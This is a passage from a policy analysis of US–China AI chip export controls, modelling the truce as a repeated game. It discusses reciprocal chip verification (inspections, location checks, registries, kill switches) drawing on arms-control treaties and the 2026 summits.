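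In this example, a government gains 1 from its own controls and loses 2 from the other government's controls. The gain might be leverage or a lead in technology, and the loss might be a shortage of chips or idle factories.

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, which can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose each government refrains from imposing controls until the other imposes them, and then imposes its own permanently. A government that imposes controls first gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in every later round. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if the government expects at least one later round on average, which means that the relationship must have at least a 50% chance of continuing after each round.

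Secret violations make restraint harder. If the other side takes two rounds to notice, the cheating side gains twice before the punishment starts, and the chance of continuing has to be at least 71% for restraint to hold. If detection takes four rounds, it has to be 84%. Faster verification therefore helps even if it can't physically prevent cheating. O'Gara and colleagues argue, without giving numbers, that organisations that suspect their competitors of breaking the rules may race ahead for fear of falling behind, and that verified compliance reduces that pressure.

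China's two-month extensions let each side respond quickly to a violation. But if either government became convinced that there would be no renewal in January, it would have little reason to hold back in December.

Unequal dependence changes the result more. Suppose losing Chinese minerals would lower the United States' payoff by 4, while American controls would lower China's by only 0.5 because China has developed enough chips of its own. Each still gains 1 from its own controls. If both impose them, the United States gets 0 and China gets 3.5. China would now prefer mutual controls to mutual restraint, so the threat of American retaliation could not deter it, however long the relationship lasted. To secure China's restraint, the United States would have to offer something else, such as lower tariffs.

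The same happens in reverse if the United States finds other sources of rare earths while China still needs American chips. Each government is trying to reduce its own dependence, which makes sense for each alone but weakens the truce. Export controls can speed up these efforts. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict controls backfire because the rival develops its own technology faster, while overly lenient ones let smuggling continue.

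The payoffs are invented, and the game leaves out Malaysia, Nvidia and everyone else with a stake. It also assumes that both sides agree on who broke the truce. Washington sees smuggling as the first violation and tracking as a way to stop it, while Beijing sees the American refusal to sell the chips as the first violation. If both governments think they are retaliating, they can keep punishing each other indefinitely.

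If Congress passes the defence bill in December 2026, the Chip Security Act may become law shortly before China's suspension of its rare-earth controls ends on 10 January. Beijing could ask the US to delay carrying out the Act in exchange for another extension. The narrow waiver in the June amendment would leave the Secretary of Commerce little room to agree.

### What mutual verification would exchange

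Proposals for international verification would replace rival controls with an agreement that lets each country check specified facts about the other's AI chips and gives neither a power the other lacks. The techniques, from network taps to zero-knowledge proofs, matter less to this agreement than the terms on which the two countries use them.

The first term of a reciprocal agreement is equal rights, so the United States could not demand inspections of Chinese data centres while exempting its own, as the Chip Security Act exempts chips that stay in the country. The arms-control precedents gave both sides strictly equal inspection rights. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed the United States to keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate of a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, and the Soviet Union to keep the same number at an American plant in Magna, Utah. The New START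 treaty later allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each a year.

If two countries inspect the same number of each other's chips, the country with fewer chips may get less assurance that the other is complying. Suppose the United States has 10 million AI chips and China has 2 million, and inspectors on each side examine 300 of the other's chips at random. If 1% of a country's chips were non-compliant, the inspectors would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. But 1% is 100,000 chips in the United States and only 20,000 in China. To have the same chance of picking at least one of 20,000 non-compliant chips among 10 million, Chinese inspectors would have to examine about 1,500. Negotiators would have to choose between equal quotas, which would favour the country with more chips, and equal chances of detecting the same number of non-compliant chips, which would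 subject that country to more inspections.

Both sides would also need to trust the equipment. Arms-control treaties let the host country examine inspectors' instruments before use, to make sure a radiation detector wasn't also a spying device. Verification designs from 2025 and 2026 apply this idea to AI. Aarne and Petrie propose designing the hardware jointly, and Cankaya and colleagues would let a developer see everything the verifier's processor sends out.

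A bilateral agreement would break down if only one state could remotely disable the other's chips. Ansari rates remote disablement as well suited to enforcing such an agreement, because it gives one side leverage after the sale, but thinks its political feasibility depends on whether both states can share the authority to use it. Equal authority would still leave an imbalance. If each government could disable the chips it had exported to the other, China could lose much of its computing power overnight, whereas the United States has hardly any Chinese AI chips to lose. An agreement limited to verification, with no power to disable chips, would avoid this imbalance.

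Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of member states and has no switch to shut down a reactor remotely. An inspector who finds a violation reports it, and governments decide what to do. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting one member request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another. No government requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so a right to inspect is useful only if members are willing to use it.

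Nuclear inspections are also easier in some ways, because radioactive material emits radiation that can be detected at a border, and nobody can copy the material. AI chips emit nothing distinctive, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it as often as they like. An inspector who found an illegal training run a month late could have the chips removed but could not be sure of recovering every copy of the model.

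China could gain better access to chips by accepting inspections. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators who could monitor how chips were used might have less need to keep them from a rival. They caution that officials would need extremely high confidence before relaxing the rules and would probably keep other safeguards. They think monitoring could more realistically spare third countries from new restrictions. The November 2026 rule nonetheless restricted five such countries before Congress had required any location checks.

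Political trust can fail even when inspections work. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over the war in Ukraine. An AI agreement would need rules for such a break, especially to prevent one side from keeping secrets or controls that the other had surrendered.

### What the two countries agreed in autumn 2026

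The United States and China agreed on some things about AI in autumn 2026, but the reported terms did not include verification. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials held an AI dialogue shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

After the summit, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. It wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They reached no binding agreement on AI, and the US trade representative,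 Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

On 19 November the presidents met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US officials later said that both leaders wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

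Chip monitoring would do little to verify that promise. A location check can show where a chip is, and a workload check might show that it is running a model, but neither can show whether an officer thought about a target before approving a strike. The existing designs would be much better suited to verifying a limit on the size of training runs, but neither government has announced one.

The incident channel is more promising as a first step, since a government that reports an accident may later have to answer questions about it. Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The superpowers set up that hotline in 1963 but did not agree to inspect each other's missile plants until 1987, and AI governance may not have 24 years. Ansari expects the concentration of chip manufacturing, which makes hardware rules enforceable, to weaken by about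 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. The least mature mechanisms need five and a half to eight years to develop and deploy, so if work began in January 2027, they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

### Would a US mandate help or hinder an agreement?

Supporters of mutual verification could welcome a US mandate as practice, because the Commerce Department would learn how often compliant chips fail a location check, what an audit costs and how smugglers try to cheat. Ansari recommends that countries start coordinating now on standards for chip registries, customer checks and secure hardware, before the harder mechanisms are ready. Registries also suit a treaty because they resemble the nuclear material accounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks.

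However, a system that Washington built for itself would need changes before China could rely on it.

| Part of a US mandate | Could a US–China agreement reuse it? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Ping methods and software | Yes | Both sides inspect the code and run landmarks |
| Audit procedures | Mostly | Each side's inspectors visit the other's data centres |
| Register of chips | Partly | It includes chips in the United States and Chinese-made chips |
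| Keys that Nvidia installs | Only with safeguards | Each side can check how the other's manufacturers create and store keys |
| Commerce's power to change the rules | No | Changes need both governments' consent |

The practical knowledge would transfer more easily than the institutions. Verifiers would gain that knowledge from pings and audits, which are also the least threatening parts of the mandate. They would learn little from a kill switch, which would also confirm Beijing's worst suspicion.

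There is less evidence that a mandate destroys trust than China's statements suggest. Trump and Xi still met and agreed on guardrails three days after the United States tightened its chip rules in November. China published its own draft technology controls in October, while the two countries were making progress on AI safety (PBS News, *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI*, 2026). Both governments evidently expect to negotiate and impose controls at the same time.

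Admitting a rival's inspectors to a data centre is a much bigger concession than talking about guardrails, and Chinese officials might refuse if they thought American tracking existed only to keep chips from them. A mandate that gave the Commerce Department a secret register and did not rule out a kill switch would make that refusal easier to justify.

With small changes, Congress could keep a reciprocal arrangement with China possible. Besides banning kill switches and requiring the location software to be public, it could let a jointly run system replace the American one if the two countries reached an agreement. The June amendment may already allow that replacement, because its list of acceptable mechanisms is open-ended. Extending checks to some data centres in the United States would be more contentious, but without this step American negotiators would be asking China to accept checks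 that their own companies did not face.

The Super Intelligence Dialogue could also try mutual checks on a small scale. Each government could name one civilian data centre with 1,000 AI chips and let the other government time the chips' replies for three months. The test would reveal almost nothing new, since both governments would already have declared the location and number of chips. American engineers would first want to know how the Chinese chips stored their keys, and Chinese engineers would want to know the same about Nvidia's.
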